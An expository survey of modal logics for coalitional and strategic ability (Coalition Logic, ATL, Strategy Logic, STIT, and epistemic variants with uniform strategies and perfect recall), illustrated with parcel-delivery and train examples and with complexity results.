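Marc Pauly's Coalition Logic covers a single step. Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, took its central idea from social choice theory, which studies voting and other ways of making collective decisions. A coalition C can guarantee φ if its members have moves that make φ true next, whatever moves everyone else makes. The formula for this is ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ. (Pauly's later notation is [C]φ, which would look like a STIT formula here.)

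In *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, Pauly (2002) attaches a game to every state. Each agent chooses a move, and the combination of moves determines the next state. Pauly explains that giving each agent its own separate actions isn't enough. If Ann's action leads to one state and Ben's to another, we still don't know what happens when they act at the same time.

A standard example is a voting procedure that gives two people equal power over two outcomes. Suppose Ann and Ben must decide whether their parcels go by road or by rail, and want a procedure with these properties:

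- Exactly one of the two outcomes results, whatever they do.
- Together they can guarantee road, and together they can guarantee rail.
- Neither of them can guarantee either outcome alone.

An ordinary vote with a rule for ties fails the last requirement. If a tie means rail, either Ann or Ben can guarantee rail alone by voting for it. A procedure that works is for each of them to put down a coin, with the parcels going by road if the coins show the same side and by rail if they don't. Finding such a procedure is a satisfiability problem, because the requirements are all formulas of Coalition Logic and any model of them is a procedure that meets them.

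An agent may be unable to guarantee an outcome even when the other agent can't prevent it. In the coin example, whichever side Ben shows, Ann could match it, so Ben can't prevent road on his own. But Ann can't guarantee road either, because she has to choose without knowing his choice.

If Ann can guarantee φ and Ben can guarantee ψ, then together they can guarantee φ ∧ ψ. So if Ann can guarantee φ, Ben can't guarantee ¬φ. A single agent's powers don't combine in this way. Ann may be able to drive, which guarantees that petrol burns, or wait, which guarantees that none does, but she can't do both.

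According to a theorem of Pauly's, any assignment of powers to coalitions that obeys certain principles of this kind comes from some game, at least if there are finitely many outcomes. Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini note that the link between the logic and games relies on this theorem. Because of the theorem, a designer can decide who should have which powers before working out the moves.

*A minimal coalition logic* (2024) identifies three assumptions behind standard coalition logic: every coalition always has a joint move, separate coalitions can always combine their moves, and the moves of all agents together have a unique outcome. The second assumption fails if Ann and Ben can each take the last seat on the train. The paper gives a complete logic that needs none of them.

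### From single moves to strategies

Delivering the parcel may take several steps. Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, extends guarantees to whole courses of events. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman published a first version of *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* in 1997 and a fuller one in 2002. They wanted to specify open systems, whose behaviour depends partly on an environment that the designer doesn't control.

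Their models, called concurrent game structures, have finitely many agents and states and specify which propositions are true in each state. In every state, each agent has at least one available move, and each combination of the agents' moves leads to exactly one next state.

A strategy gives an agent a move for every finite sequence of states that may have occurred so far. Once the members of a coalition C have chosen strategies, the outcomes are all the histories that can occur if the members follow their strategies and the other agents move freely. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F p is true if the members of C have strategies such that p is true at some point in every outcome.

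This generalises the two operators of branching time. If the coalition is empty, no moves are fixed, so every history is an outcome and ⟨⟨nobody⟩⟩F p means A F p. If it contains everyone, the strategies leave only one history, so ⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩F p means E F p. Other coalitions fall between these two cases. At the start of the two-step errand, ⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩F s is false because Ben can close the bridge both times, and ⟨⟨Ben⟩⟩F s is false because Ann can keep waiting.

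The difference between what can happen and what an agent can guarantee matters when engineers write specifications. Alur and colleagues describe a multiprocessor in which no processor should ever be permanently blocked from a memory cell. Engineers had expressed this by requiring that there always be some possible future in which a processor a eventually reads and writes. A system can meet this requirement even if a gets access only when all the other processors cooperate. The formulas ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write instead require that a be able to get access whatever the others do.

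### Working backwards from the station

To check such a formula, we can work backwards from the states where the goal is true. Suppose Ann and Ben now take turns, and there are four states:

| State | Who chooses | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | Ann | bridge if she drives, missed if she waits |
| Bridge | Ben | station if he opens it, missed if he closes it |
| Station | nobody | station |
| Missed | nobody | missed |

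The algorithm starts with the set containing only the station. In each round it adds every state from which the coalition can force the next state to be in the set, and it stops when there is nothing to add. A state where a coalition member has the turn is added if at least one move leads into the set, and a state where somebody else has the turn is added only if *every* move does.

| Round | Ann alone | Ben alone | Ann and Ben |
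|---|---|---|---|
| Start | station | station | station |
| 1 | nothing to add | add bridge | add bridge |
| 2 | – | nothing to add | add depot |
| 3 | – | – | nothing to add |

Ann alone can't guarantee arrival from the bridge, because Ben could close it. She can't guarantee it from the depot either, because neither of her moves leads directly to the station. She can therefore guarantee it only when the parcel is already at the station. Ben can also guarantee it from the bridge, but not from the depot, where Ann could wait. Together they can guarantee it from every state except the one in which the parcel has missed the train.

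For "always", the algorithm starts with a large set and removes states. To find where Ann can guarantee G ¬s, we start with the depot, the bridge and missed. We remove the bridge because Ben could open it. We keep the depot because Ann can wait there, which leads to missed, and missed is still in the set. This leaves the depot and missed, which are exactly the states where Ben can't guarantee arrival. The two sets match because, when agents take turns, either a coalition can guarantee a result or the remaining agents can prevent it. Neither is true in the two-coin procedure, where the agents move simultaneously.

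The method works because of an equivalence:

⟨⟨C⟩⟩F p ↔ p ∨ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F p

A coalition C can guarantee that p comes true exactly when p is already true or C can force the next state to be one from which it can guarantee p. The set we computed is the smallest one that satisfies this equivalence. Its definition has the same form as the μ-calculus formula for E F s, with "some next state" replaced by "a next state that C can force".

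### How hard are the two problems?

Alur and colleagues prove that ATL model checking is P-complete and takes time proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula. But they warn that the number of states typically grows exponentially with the size of the system's description. A program with thirty yes-or-no variables can have over a billion states. The number of transitions can also grow exponentially with the number of agents, because each combination of the agents' moves counts as a separate transition.

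Satisfiability is harder. Van Drimmelen proved that it takes exponential time for ATL with a fixed set of agents, and that this is optimal. The same method gave only a doubly exponential bound when the agents weren't fixed in advance. Walther, Lutz and colleagues showed in *ATL Satisfiability is Indeed ExpTime-Complete* that exponential time is enough in that case too. Pauly had found that satisfiability is easier for Coalition Logic, where it is PSPACE-complete. It would be only NP-complete if agents couldn't combine their strategies in a coalition.

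In ATL, a coalition operator must come directly before each temporal operator. ATL* drops this restriction. For example, ⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩(F s ∧ F o) means that Ann has one strategy by which she visits both the station and the post office. If each visit brings her back to the depot, a strategy based only on her current state would send her to the same place every time, so she has to remember where she has been. For plain ATL formulas, strategies without memory are always enough.

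This extra expressive power increases computational complexity. Alur and colleagues show that ATL* model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete, although it takes only polynomial time for formulas of bounded length. Schewe's *ATL\* Satisfiability is 2EXPTIME-complete* shows that satisfiability has the same complexity, whereas for ATL and many similar logics it is considerably harder than model checking. Much of the difficulty comes from nesting coalition operators. Goranko and Vester prove that without nesting, ATL* satisfiability is only PSPACE-complete.

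Strategy Logic goes further by treating strategies as objects that a formula can name. One can write "there is a strategy x such that, for every strategy y, …" and then assign x to Ben and y to Ann. *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011) shows that model checking is polynomial in the size of the model but non-elementary in the formula, so no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time it takes. A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning about Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2016), proves that satisfiability is undecidable. No program could even list all the valid formulas, so the logic can't have a complete set of axioms that a program could use.

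Both papers also study a one-goal fragment, in which each group of strategy quantifiers applies to a single temporal goal. This fragment can express everything ATL* can and more, with no higher complexity.

| Logic | Model checking | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition Logic | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| ATL* | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
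| One-goal Strategy Logic | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Strategy Logic | non-elementary | undecidable |

### Strategies that the next operator forgets

Strategy Logic is worth considering despite this cost because ATL forgets strategies. Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga, in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, give an example with a shared resource that an agent can use only once. Suppose Ann has a pass for one trip in a hired van, and p means that she is using the van. While the pass is unused, this formula is true:

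⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩G ⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩X p

The only strategy that makes the formula true is for Ann never to use the pass. The formula seems to mean that she can keep the van available to her at all times, but at each moment she could use it next only by abandoning the strategy she chose under the first ⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩. The second ⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩ allows this because it lets her choose a new strategy.

Herzig (2013), in *Logics for multi-agent systems*, gives a similar example of someone who has a strategy for staying married forever but always keeps the ability to be unmarried at the next moment. This sounds less paradoxical, since many people stay married while still able to divorce. Ågotnes and colleagues accept that both readings are useful. They compare strategies in ATL to intentions that an agent may revise at the next choice, and strategies in game theory to commitments that it can't revise.

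To express commitments, they delete all the moves that the chosen strategy rules out before evaluating the rest of the formula. Ann's formula is then false. Whether strategies have memory also starts to matter. Suppose Ann wants to leave the pass unused for one step and then use it. A strategy without memory prescribes the same move both times because she is in the same state, and she can't switch because her other moves have been deleted.

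Laroussinie and Markey (2014), in *Augmenting ATL with strategy contexts*, are more flexible. Agents keep following their strategies until the formula gives them new ones. Let ⟨·Ben·⟩ be the version of ⟨⟨Ben⟩⟩ that remembers. At the depot, this formula is true:

⟨·Ben·⟩(⟨·Ann·⟩F s ∧ ⟨·Ann·⟩G ¬s)

Ben has a policy that leaves the delivery up to Ann. If he always opens the bridge, she can deliver the parcel by driving and prevent the delivery by waiting. With the ordinary operators the formula is false, because the inner ⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩ discards Ben's policy. He may then close the bridge, so Ann can't guarantee that the parcel arrives.

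Laroussinie and Markey show that this is a real limit of ATL by comparing two small games. In each, two players each choose a number, and the game either stays in its starting state or moves to one of two other states. When the players choose from two numbers, the second player can reach only one of the other states, whatever the first player chooses. When they choose from three, the first player has a move that lets the second reach either one. No ATL* formula can express this difference. Laroussinie and Markey also describe a server that must keep two clients from using a resource at once while leaving each client some way to get access. The clients have to rely on the server's policy, so the logic must keep that policy fixed when evaluating what the clients can do.

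With strategy contexts, Ann can change her earlier strategy if a later operator names her again. To express that she keeps her strategy with the pass, we have to put the empty coalition in the second operator, so that she doesn't choose a new one. In Strategy Logic, we would use the same variable for her strategy throughout.

Model checking with contexts is complete for a tower of *k* exponentials, where *k* is the number of nested strategy operators in the formula. Satisfiability is undecidable in general, but decidable if the agents take turns. Herzig mentions another repair, which names the actions an agent commits to instead of recording a whole strategy. This lowers the complexity to that of ATL.

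### Power without preferences

ATL also doesn't represent what agents want. Pauly points out that its kind of game is strictly a "game form", because a game in the usual sense also specifies which outcomes each player prefers. At the depot, ⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩F s is false because Ben could close the bridge, even if he wants the delivery as much as she does. ⟨⟨Ann, Ben⟩⟩F s is true even if he has no interest in helping her.

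Alur and colleagues partly remedy this by assuming that some behaviour never occurs. In one of their examples, a train asks permission to enter a railway crossing, and a controller can grant, deny or delay the request. The train can't guarantee that it will ever enter. But if the controller can't keep refusing forever when it receives infinitely many requests, the train can guarantee entry by asking again after every refusal. Such a fairness assumption limits what the controller does without explaining why it would behave that way.

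*Reasoning about cooperation, actions and preferences* argues that a theory of cooperative ability should include both actions and preferences. A survey by Ågotnes, Dunne and colleagues describes logics that add goals to Coalition Logic to express when a coalition can satisfy its members. Strategy Logic can express that a combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy.

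We can't always predict what agents will do from what they want. Suppose Ann and Ben both want a parcel to arrive. In one equilibrium, Ann drives and Ben opens the bridge. In another, Ann waits and Ben plans to close the bridge, since neither can get the parcel delivered by changing strategy alone. We can exclude the second equilibrium by requiring that Ben's plan would still make sense if Ann did reach the bridge.

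Even agents with the same aim may fail to coordinate. Together, Ann and Ben can guarantee that the two coins match, but if they can't communicate, neither knows which side to show. *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* studies cases like this, where a coalition can't use a winning strategy because its members can't coordinate. ATL counts the coalition as able to win if a suitable combination of strategies exists.

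### The same powers in STIT

Broersen, Herzig and Troquard (2006) proved that Coalition Logic can be translated into STIT. The translation turns ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ into E [C] X φ and each proposition p into A p. It adds A because whether p is true at a moment can depend on the history in STIT, but not in Coalition Logic.

ATL also needs an operator for strategies. In *Embedding Alternating-time Temporal Logic in Strategic STIT Logic of Agency*, Broersen, Herzig and Troquard use one suggested by Horty, which means that C has a strategy such that φ is true on every history the strategy allows. Horty combines "it is possible" and "C sees to it by a strategy" in a single operator because a history doesn't determine which strategy an agent is following. Each history through a moment belongs to exactly one of an agent's choices there, but several strategies may allow it. Suppose Ann drives, Ben opens the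 bridge and the parcel arrives on the first attempt. Ann may have planned to try again after a failure or to give up, but the history is the same either way.

The translation also requires two assumptions that STIT doesn't normally make. Time must proceed in steps, and the choices of all the agents together must determine the next moment. STIT normally allows several histories to remain open after everyone has chosen, so chance can affect the result, while ATL has to model chance as an extra agent.

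Under these assumptions, the philosophers and the computer scientists were describing the same powers. The main difference is that ATL covers only what agents could do. It can express that Ben is able to keep the parcel from arriving, but not that he is doing so now, which we need to know to hold him responsible. This restriction probably helps explain why satisfiability is decidable for ATL but not for STIT with groups. In the translation of Coalition Logic, E comes directly before every group operator, so a formula can't hold one agent's actual choice fixed while comparing the choices of others.

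*CTL.STIT* proposes a strategic STIT logic for checking system properties that ATL can't express. In *Using STIT theory to talk about strategies*, Broersen and Herzig (2016) argue that such logics also disambiguate apparent paradoxes about ability in ATL. In the pass example, Ann *is seeing to it* that the pass stays unused, and at each moment she *could* use it. STIT has separate operators for these two facts, so both can be true without Ann following two strategies at once.

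## What can agents guarantee when they see only part of the situation?

ATL lets a strategy depend on anything in the current state, including things the agent can't see. Suppose Ann is in the station hall with her parcel. Carol, who controls the signals, sends the train to platform 1 or platform 2, and Ann then has time to carry the parcel to one of them. The departure board is broken, so Ann can't tell w1, where the train is at platform 1, from w2, where it is at platform 2. In each state she can get the parcel to the train by going to the right platform, but no single choice of platform works in both.

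In ATL, "go to platform 1 in w1 and to platform 2 in w2" is an acceptable strategy, so ⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩F loaded is true even before Carol decides, where loaded means that the parcel is on the train.

In 2002, Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge added knowledge operators to ATL to form the logic ATEL. But the operator Know doesn't change which strategies Ann may use. ⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩X loaded is true at w1 and at w2, so Know_Ann ⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩X loaded is true as well. According to ATEL, Ann knows that she can get the parcel on board, although she can only guess how.

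*Constructive Knowledge*, by Jamroga and Ågotnes, illustrates the problem with a banker who sets the code of a safe to 0 or 1, and a robber who then has one attempt to open it. A wrong code locks the robber in the vault. In ATEL, the robber knows from the start that the safe can be opened. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) describes a blocker who cuts connections in a network to stop a runner. If the blocker knows only that the runner is at one of two points, it has to guess which connection to cut, but ATEL again counts it as knowing that it can win.

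An example of Herzig's shows that the same difficulty arises when the only actions are public announcements. You know that p and q are both true. Of two other people, B and C, one knows p and the other knows q, but you don't know who knows which. You want B to learn both facts without C learning both. If B knows p, you can announce "if p then q", which gives B the missing fact and tells C nothing new. If B knows q, you need to announce "if q then p". A suitable announcement exists in either case, but you don't know which one it is.

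### The same action in situations that look the same

The usual remedy is to allow only uniform strategies. A strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same action in any two states that the agent can't tell apart. A coalition's strategy is uniform if each member's part is uniform. The definition assumes that agents know which actions are available to them, so an agent must have the same actions available in states that look the same to it.

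Once Carol has decided, Ann has two relevant uniform strategies: go to platform 1 whatever the state, or go to platform 2 whatever the state. Before Carol decides, neither strategy guarantees delivery, so ⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩F loaded is now correctly false at that point.

Uniformity requires a way to identify the same action in different states. ATL names actions, but STIT represents a choice as a set of histories, and choices at different moments needn't have any histories in common. So a STIT tree doesn't show that Ann's going to platform 1 in w1 is the same action as one she could take in w2. In *Knowing How to Play*, Herzig and Troquard (2006) add a relation that links choices of the same type. *Doing without action types* argues that STIT can handle these puzzles about knowledge and action without such types.

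A uniform strategy can include actions that gather information. In one of Herzig and Troquard's examples, a blind agent wants the light to be on but doesn't know whether it already is. It has no uniform strategy if it can only flip the switch or leave it alone. If it can also touch the bulb, it can do that first and then decide whether to flip the switch.

### Knowing that a strategy exists and knowing which one

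Restricting Ann to uniform strategies doesn't fully solve her problem. If the train is at platform 1, the uniform strategy "go to platform 1 whatever the state" works. She knows that *some* uniform strategy works, since one does in w1 and another does in w2, but she doesn't know which one to follow.

Wojciech Jamroga and Wiebe van der Hoek drew this distinction in 2004, using terms from the philosophy of language. An agent has a strategy *de dicto* if it knows that some strategy will win, and *de re* if there is a particular strategy that it knows will win. The table separates these claims from the weaker claim that a winning strategy exists. In the second row, the train is in fact running.

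| Situation | Does a uniform winning strategy exist? | Does Ann know that one exists? | Does she know of a particular one that it wins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol hasn't chosen a platform | no | no | no |
| Carol has chosen, but for all Ann knows the train is cancelled | yes | no | no |
| Carol has chosen, and Ann knows that the train is running | yes | yes | no |
| The same, but the board works | yes | yes | yes |

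ATEL's original operator expresses only that Ann might happen to act in a way that gets the parcel on board, which is weaker than any of these claims.

On the *objective* reading of ⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩, her strategy only has to work from the actual state, while on the *subjective* reading the same strategy must work from every state she considers possible. At w1, ⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩X loaded is true only on the objective reading.

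For a single step, one can also express the difference by naming actions. At w1, "For some action a, Ann knows that a will get the parcel on board" is false, but "Ann knows that some action will get the parcel on board" is true. Herzig and Troquard do something similar in STIT, where their formula for knowing how to act means that Ann has a choice by which she would *knowingly* see to the result.

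Jamroga and Ågotnes wanted to express all these claims by combining one strategy operator with different knowledge operators. They evaluate formulas at sets of states as well as single states. ⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩X loaded is true at a set if one uniform strategy works from every state in it. They then add an operator for constructive knowledge, written here as Constr. It differs from Know as follows:

- Know_Ann φ is true at w1 if φ is true at w1 and also true at w2, with each state checked separately.
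- Constr_Ann φ is true at w1 if φ is true at the set {w1, w2}, with both states checked together.

So Know_Ann ⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩X loaded is true at w1, because the strategy may differ from state to state. Constr_Ann ⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩X loaded is false, because Ann would need a single strategy that works in both states, and she has none. The name Constr comes from constructivism in mathematics, which holds that proving something exists requires producing an example of it.

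The drawback is that negation behaves strangely, because a negated formula is true at a set whenever the formula itself isn't. Since no single strategy works for {w1, w2}, Constr_Ann ¬⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩X loaded is true at w1. But ¬⟨⟨Ann⟩⟩X loaded is false at w1, because Ann does have a strategy that works from there. She can therefore constructively "know" something false, and constructive knowledge obeys KD45, the usual logic of belief, instead of S5. Jamroga and Ågotnes show that restricting the formulas that may follow Constr restores the principle that whatever is known is true.

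### What must a group know?

With several agents, we must also ask who has to know the strategy. Herzig and Troquard describe a blind agent who can reach a light switch and a lame agent who can see the lamp but can't reach the switch. These two agents can make sure the light is on if they talk to each other. Two blind agents who each control one switch may fail even if they tell each other everything they know, when the light is on only if both switches are in the same position. In ATEL, however, both pairs have *common knowledge* that they can succeed, meaning that they all know it, all know that they all know it, and so on.

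Herzig and Troquard think a coalition should count as able to do whatever its members could do after sharing their information. Logicians call this pooled information distributed knowledge. Agents who can't communicate need a stronger kind of knowledge, because each has to work out the same strategy alone and rely on the others to do so too.

Jamroga and Ågotnes illustrate the gap with two robots, each holding one card from a pack of an ace, a king and a queen. Each robot sees only its own card. Robot *a* can keep its card or swap it for the one left over. At the same time, robot *b* can keep the usual ranking or change it so that the queen beats the ace, while the ace still beats the king and the king still beats the queen. Both robots want *a* to end up with the better card.

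Suppose *a* has the ace and *b* has the queen. They win if *a* keeps its card and *b* leaves the ranking alone. Robot *a* can't rule out that *b* has the king, and *b* can't rule out that *a* has it, but the same actions would win in those cases too. Both robots therefore know that this strategy works.

But they don't have common knowledge of it. If *b* had the king, *b* would consider it possible that *a* had the queen. If *a* had the queen, *a* would consider it possible that *b* had the ace. With the queen, *a* must swap if *b* has the king and keep its card if *b* has the ace, so no uniform joint strategy wins in every deal in this chain. For the same reason, the robots have no winning joint strategy before the cards are dealt.

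The person who identifies the strategy need not be the one who carries it out. In another of Jamroga and Ågotnes's examples, a company can't tell whether the market is bad, good for small firms or dominated by a few large ones. One consultant can recognise a market dominated by large firms, and another can recognise a bad market. If the market is good for small firms, neither consultant can tell alone, but together they can rule out the other two possibilities and tell the company what to do. Jamroga and van der Hoek's logic ATOL has operators that specify who must identify the strategy, and whether they must do so separately, by pooling their information or as common knowledge.

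Some agents can never have common knowledge of the current state, however long they wait. Farestam and Gurov (2025), in *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information*, prove this for a game in which one agent acts without seeing the state and the other sees the state but can neither act nor observe the first agent's actions.

Even agents who see the whole state may not know what the others intend to do. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) therefore separates information about other agents' strategies from information about the state. If Ann has told Ben which platform she will go to, he can know where the parcel will be next without seeing any more of the station.

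### Memory

Memory makes no difference to plain ATL formulas when agents see the whole state, but it does when they see only part of it. Suppose the board works, but after reading it Ann has to go through a tunnel and then turn left for platform 1 or right for platform 2. The tunnel looks the same whichever platform she needs. If her strategy can depend only on what she sees now, she must turn the same way in both cases, so she needs to remember the board to be sure of reaching the correct platform.

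In a strategy with perfect recall, an agent's action can depend on everything it has observed so far. Such a strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same action after any two sequences of states that have the same length and look the same to the agent at every step.

In 2004 Pierre-Yves Schobbens pointed out that information and memory are independent choices, which gives four versions of ATL. The table shows how hard it is to check a formula in each:

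| | Perfect recall | No memory |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Agents see part of the state | undecidable | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |

Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems. In Schobbens's versions with partial information, every member of a coalition must know that the joint strategy works, but this doesn't need to be common knowledge among them.

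Assuming that agents have no memory is less restrictive than it sounds, because a designer can store memories in the states themselves. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) explicitly assumes that they are stored there. If the model has one tunnel state where Ann remembers "platform 1" and another where she remembers "platform 2", she can tell the two states apart without perfect recall.

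### Why working backwards no longer works

The algorithm that works backwards from the goal gives the wrong answer in the platform example. It adds w1 and w2 to the set of winning states, because going to platform 1 works in w1 and going to platform 2 works in w2. It then adds the state where Carol chooses, since both of her options lead into the set. But Ann's choices in w1 and w2 don't combine into a uniform strategy.

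A stricter algorithm, which adds w1 and w2 only if one action works in both, handles this example but fails in others. Suppose Ann can enter the station from the east or the west, and the entrances lead to corridors that look identical. She must turn left in the east corridor and right in the west one. The strategy "enter from the east and turn left" is uniform, and it works even if she has no memory. The stricter algorithm misses it because no single turn works in both corridors. One turn has to work in both only if the rest of her strategy can take her into both.

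The justification for working backwards is that a coalition can guarantee F p exactly when p is already true or the coalition can force the next state to be one from which it can guarantee F p. Both examples break this equivalence. On the objective reading, before Carol chooses, Ann can't guarantee delivery, but she gains the ability just by waiting for Carol to choose. Jamroga and Ågotnes point out the same oddity in the robber example. On the subjective reading without memory, before Ann enters the station, she can guarantee delivery, but she loses this ability once she is in the corridor because she no longer knows which corridor she is in.

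An algorithm therefore has to consider whole strategies. As *I Would If I Could* (2026) explains, the standard method for agents without memory guesses a uniform strategy, deletes the transitions it rules out and checks that the goal holds on every remaining path. If a formula nests strategy operators, the method evaluates the innermost ones first. Checking one strategy is quick, but there may be many. An agent with two actions in each of twenty situations it can tell apart has more than a million strategies.

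These results assume that the model lists every state. Verification programs usually take a compact description, such as a set of yes-or-no variables with rules for how they change. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, compare the two kinds of input for agents without memory:

| Logic | Reading | Every state listed | Compact description |
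|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition Logic | objective | P | PSPACE |
| Coalition Logic | subjective | between NP and Δ₂ᵖ | P^NEXP |
| ATL | either | Δ₂ᵖ | P^NEXP |
| ATL* | either | PSPACE | P^NEXP |

P^NEXP is defined like Δ₂ᵖ, but with a solver for problems in NEXPTIME. The entries for ATL and ATL* correct an earlier claim that these problems were NEXPTIME-complete.

In Coalition Logic, requiring agents to know which action works can make checking harder. On the objective reading, uniformity makes no difference, because each agent makes only one choice from one state. On the subjective reading, the choice must work from every state the coalition considers possible. With a compact description, this makes the problem as hard as checking ATL*.

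### Two agents who remember everything

Perfect recall is manageable for one agent because the agent can track the set of states it might be in, updating the set after each action and observation. *Qualitative Concurrent Stochastic Games with Imperfect Information* (2009) uses these sets to build a new game that makes the player's knowledge explicit. A model with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, so the new game is finite, though it may be very large.

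With two agents, each may also need to consider what the other has seen, what the other thinks it has seen, and so on, with no fixed limit. Alur and colleagues stated that model checking is undecidable in this case, relying on unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis. Others repeated the claim, but Dima and Ţiplea (2011) published the first formal proof, in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

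Dima and Ţiplea's proof uses Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. No algorithm can tell for every Turing machine whether it will ever halt. For each machine, they construct a game in which agents 1 and 2 can avoid an error forever if and only if the machine never halts. An algorithm for checking ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ok, where ok means "no error", would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

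A third agent secretly chooses a place on the tape, which is either a cell or a separator between two cells. Each history is about one place only. While the third agent moves along the tape, agents 1 and 2 each see a signal of their own from time to time, and they can distinguish places only by how often they have seen it:

| Place | Signals seen by agent 1 | Signals seen by agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
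| Cell 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Separator 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cell 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Separator 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cell 3 | 3 | 2 |

Agent 1 can't tell a cell from the separator after it, and agent 2 can't tell a separator from the cell after that. Suppose the machine is at cell 2 and its program tells it to write a symbol, move right and enter state q. The proof passes this move on to cell 3 in two steps:

1. In the history about cell 2, agent 1 can avoid an error only by performing an action that names the correct move. It has to do the same at separator 2, which looks the same to it, and there the action records the move.
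2. At separator 2, agent 2 can now avoid an error only by naming the same move. It has to do the same at cell 3, which looks the same to it, and this places the machine at cell 3 in state q.

The agents swap roles when the machine moves left. Together, the histories thus reproduce the machine's entire computation, although each history covers at most one cell. If the machine halts, every action leads to an error in the history about the cell it has reached.

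The agents need perfect recall to count the signals. Their strategies are not very complicated, since each agent only has to simulate the machine for as many steps as have passed. Dima and Ţiplea conclude that the undecidability comes mainly from how the agents' partial views overlap.

### Ways around undecidability

One response is to assume that members of a coalition share what they know before they act, as *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* (Jiang, Zhang and Perrussel, 2015) does. In the Turing machine game, the two counts together identify the place exactly, so the agents no longer have to act alike at neighbouring places and the proof fails. But this assumption doesn't suit agents who can't communicate, or who have reasons to keep things from one another.

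Another option is to require a hierarchy of information, in which the agents can be ranked so that each sees everything that those below it see. The Turing machine game has no such ranking, because each agent sees a signal that the other doesn't. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves a general theorem that carries decidability results over from games to ATL\*, including results for hierarchical games. It also shows that model checking is decidable on hierarchical instances when agents keep following their earlier strategies. A hierarchy may suit an organisation where managers see everything their staff see, but it excludes the card-playing robots, because each has private information.

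Agents may instead start with private information, provided everyone sees every later action, as when card players bid aloud. In 2017, Francesco Belardinelli and colleagues proved that model checking with public actions and perfect recall is 2EXPTIME-complete, no harder than for ATL* with complete information. In the Turing machine game, public actions would reveal which place the third agent had chosen. The restriction excludes any system where agents can act unobserved, such as one where Ben might close the bridge without Ann noticing.

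Limiting memory also makes the problem decidable. If Ann may remember only one yes-or-no fact, we can add that fact to the states and use the method for agents without memory. One such fact is enough for the tunnel, where she only has to remember which of two platforms she read. However, if the algorithm finds no strategy, she may just need more memory, and each increase in memory makes the model larger.

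Jamroga, Vadim Malvone and Aniello Murano limit how complicated a strategy may be. Their "natural" strategies are lists of rules, such as "if the board shows 1, go to platform 1; otherwise go to platform 2", with a maximum total length. Total length seems a better measure of what a person could follow than the number of states in a model. But the designer has to choose the maximum and decide which conditions the rules may mention.

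An approximate method doesn't always give an answer. For a single agent without memory, one such method combines the two faulty ways of working backwards. If the original algorithm returns no, Ann can't guarantee delivery even with complete information, so she can't without it either, because every uniform strategy is also an ordinary strategy. If the stricter algorithm returns yes, its choices form a uniform strategy, so she can guarantee delivery. In the platform and corridor examples, the original algorithm returns yes and the stricter one returns no, so the method leaves both undecided, although Ann can guarantee delivery in only one of them.

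Recent work still has to choose among these restrictions. *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025), which applies strategic reasoning to cybersecurity, leaves imperfect information for later because it generally makes the problem undecidable, and suggests handling it with approximation, bounded memory or a hybrid technique. *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (2025) connects imperfect information with hyperproperties, which compare several runs of a system, such as the requirement that changing a secret never changes what an outsider sees. Uniformity also compares runs, since it requires an agent to act the same way in any two runs that look the same to it. Researchers can therefore transfer tools between the two fields, but the general problem remains undecidable.

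According to *First-Order Coalition Logic* (2025), researchers had by then found complete axioms for Coalition Logic, ATL and a version of Coalition Logic with knowledge, but not for any fragment of Strategy Logic. The paper attributes the lack to two features of Strategy Logic: its formulas can quantify over strategies, which are functions rather than single actions, and they can alternate freely between "for some strategy" and "for every strategy". The paper's own logic avoids the first difficulty by quantifying over actions instead.

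## What is it to know how to reach a goal?

Ann may know that one of two platforms is right without knowing which one. Older work on what an agent has to know before it can act starts from such cases. Robert Moore's *A Formal Theory of Knowledge and Action* (1985) uses the example of a safe. Suppose someone has locked Ann's parcel in a safe at the depot. She knows that dialling the combination will open it, and she can turn the dial, but she doesn't know the combination.

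On Moore's analysis, "dial the combination" describes different actions in different worlds compatible with what Ann knows. In one world it means dialling 10-20-30, and in another 30-20-10. To be able to open the safe, she needs a description that picks out the same action in all these worlds, such as "dial 10-20-30", and she must know that this action is possible and will open the safe.

She doesn't need to know every step in advance. If the combination is on a slip of paper in a drawer, she can plan to read the slip and then dial, because she knows that after reading it she will know which numbers to use. To know how to carry out a sequence of actions, then, an agent must know how to take the first step and know that, after taking it, it will know how to continue.

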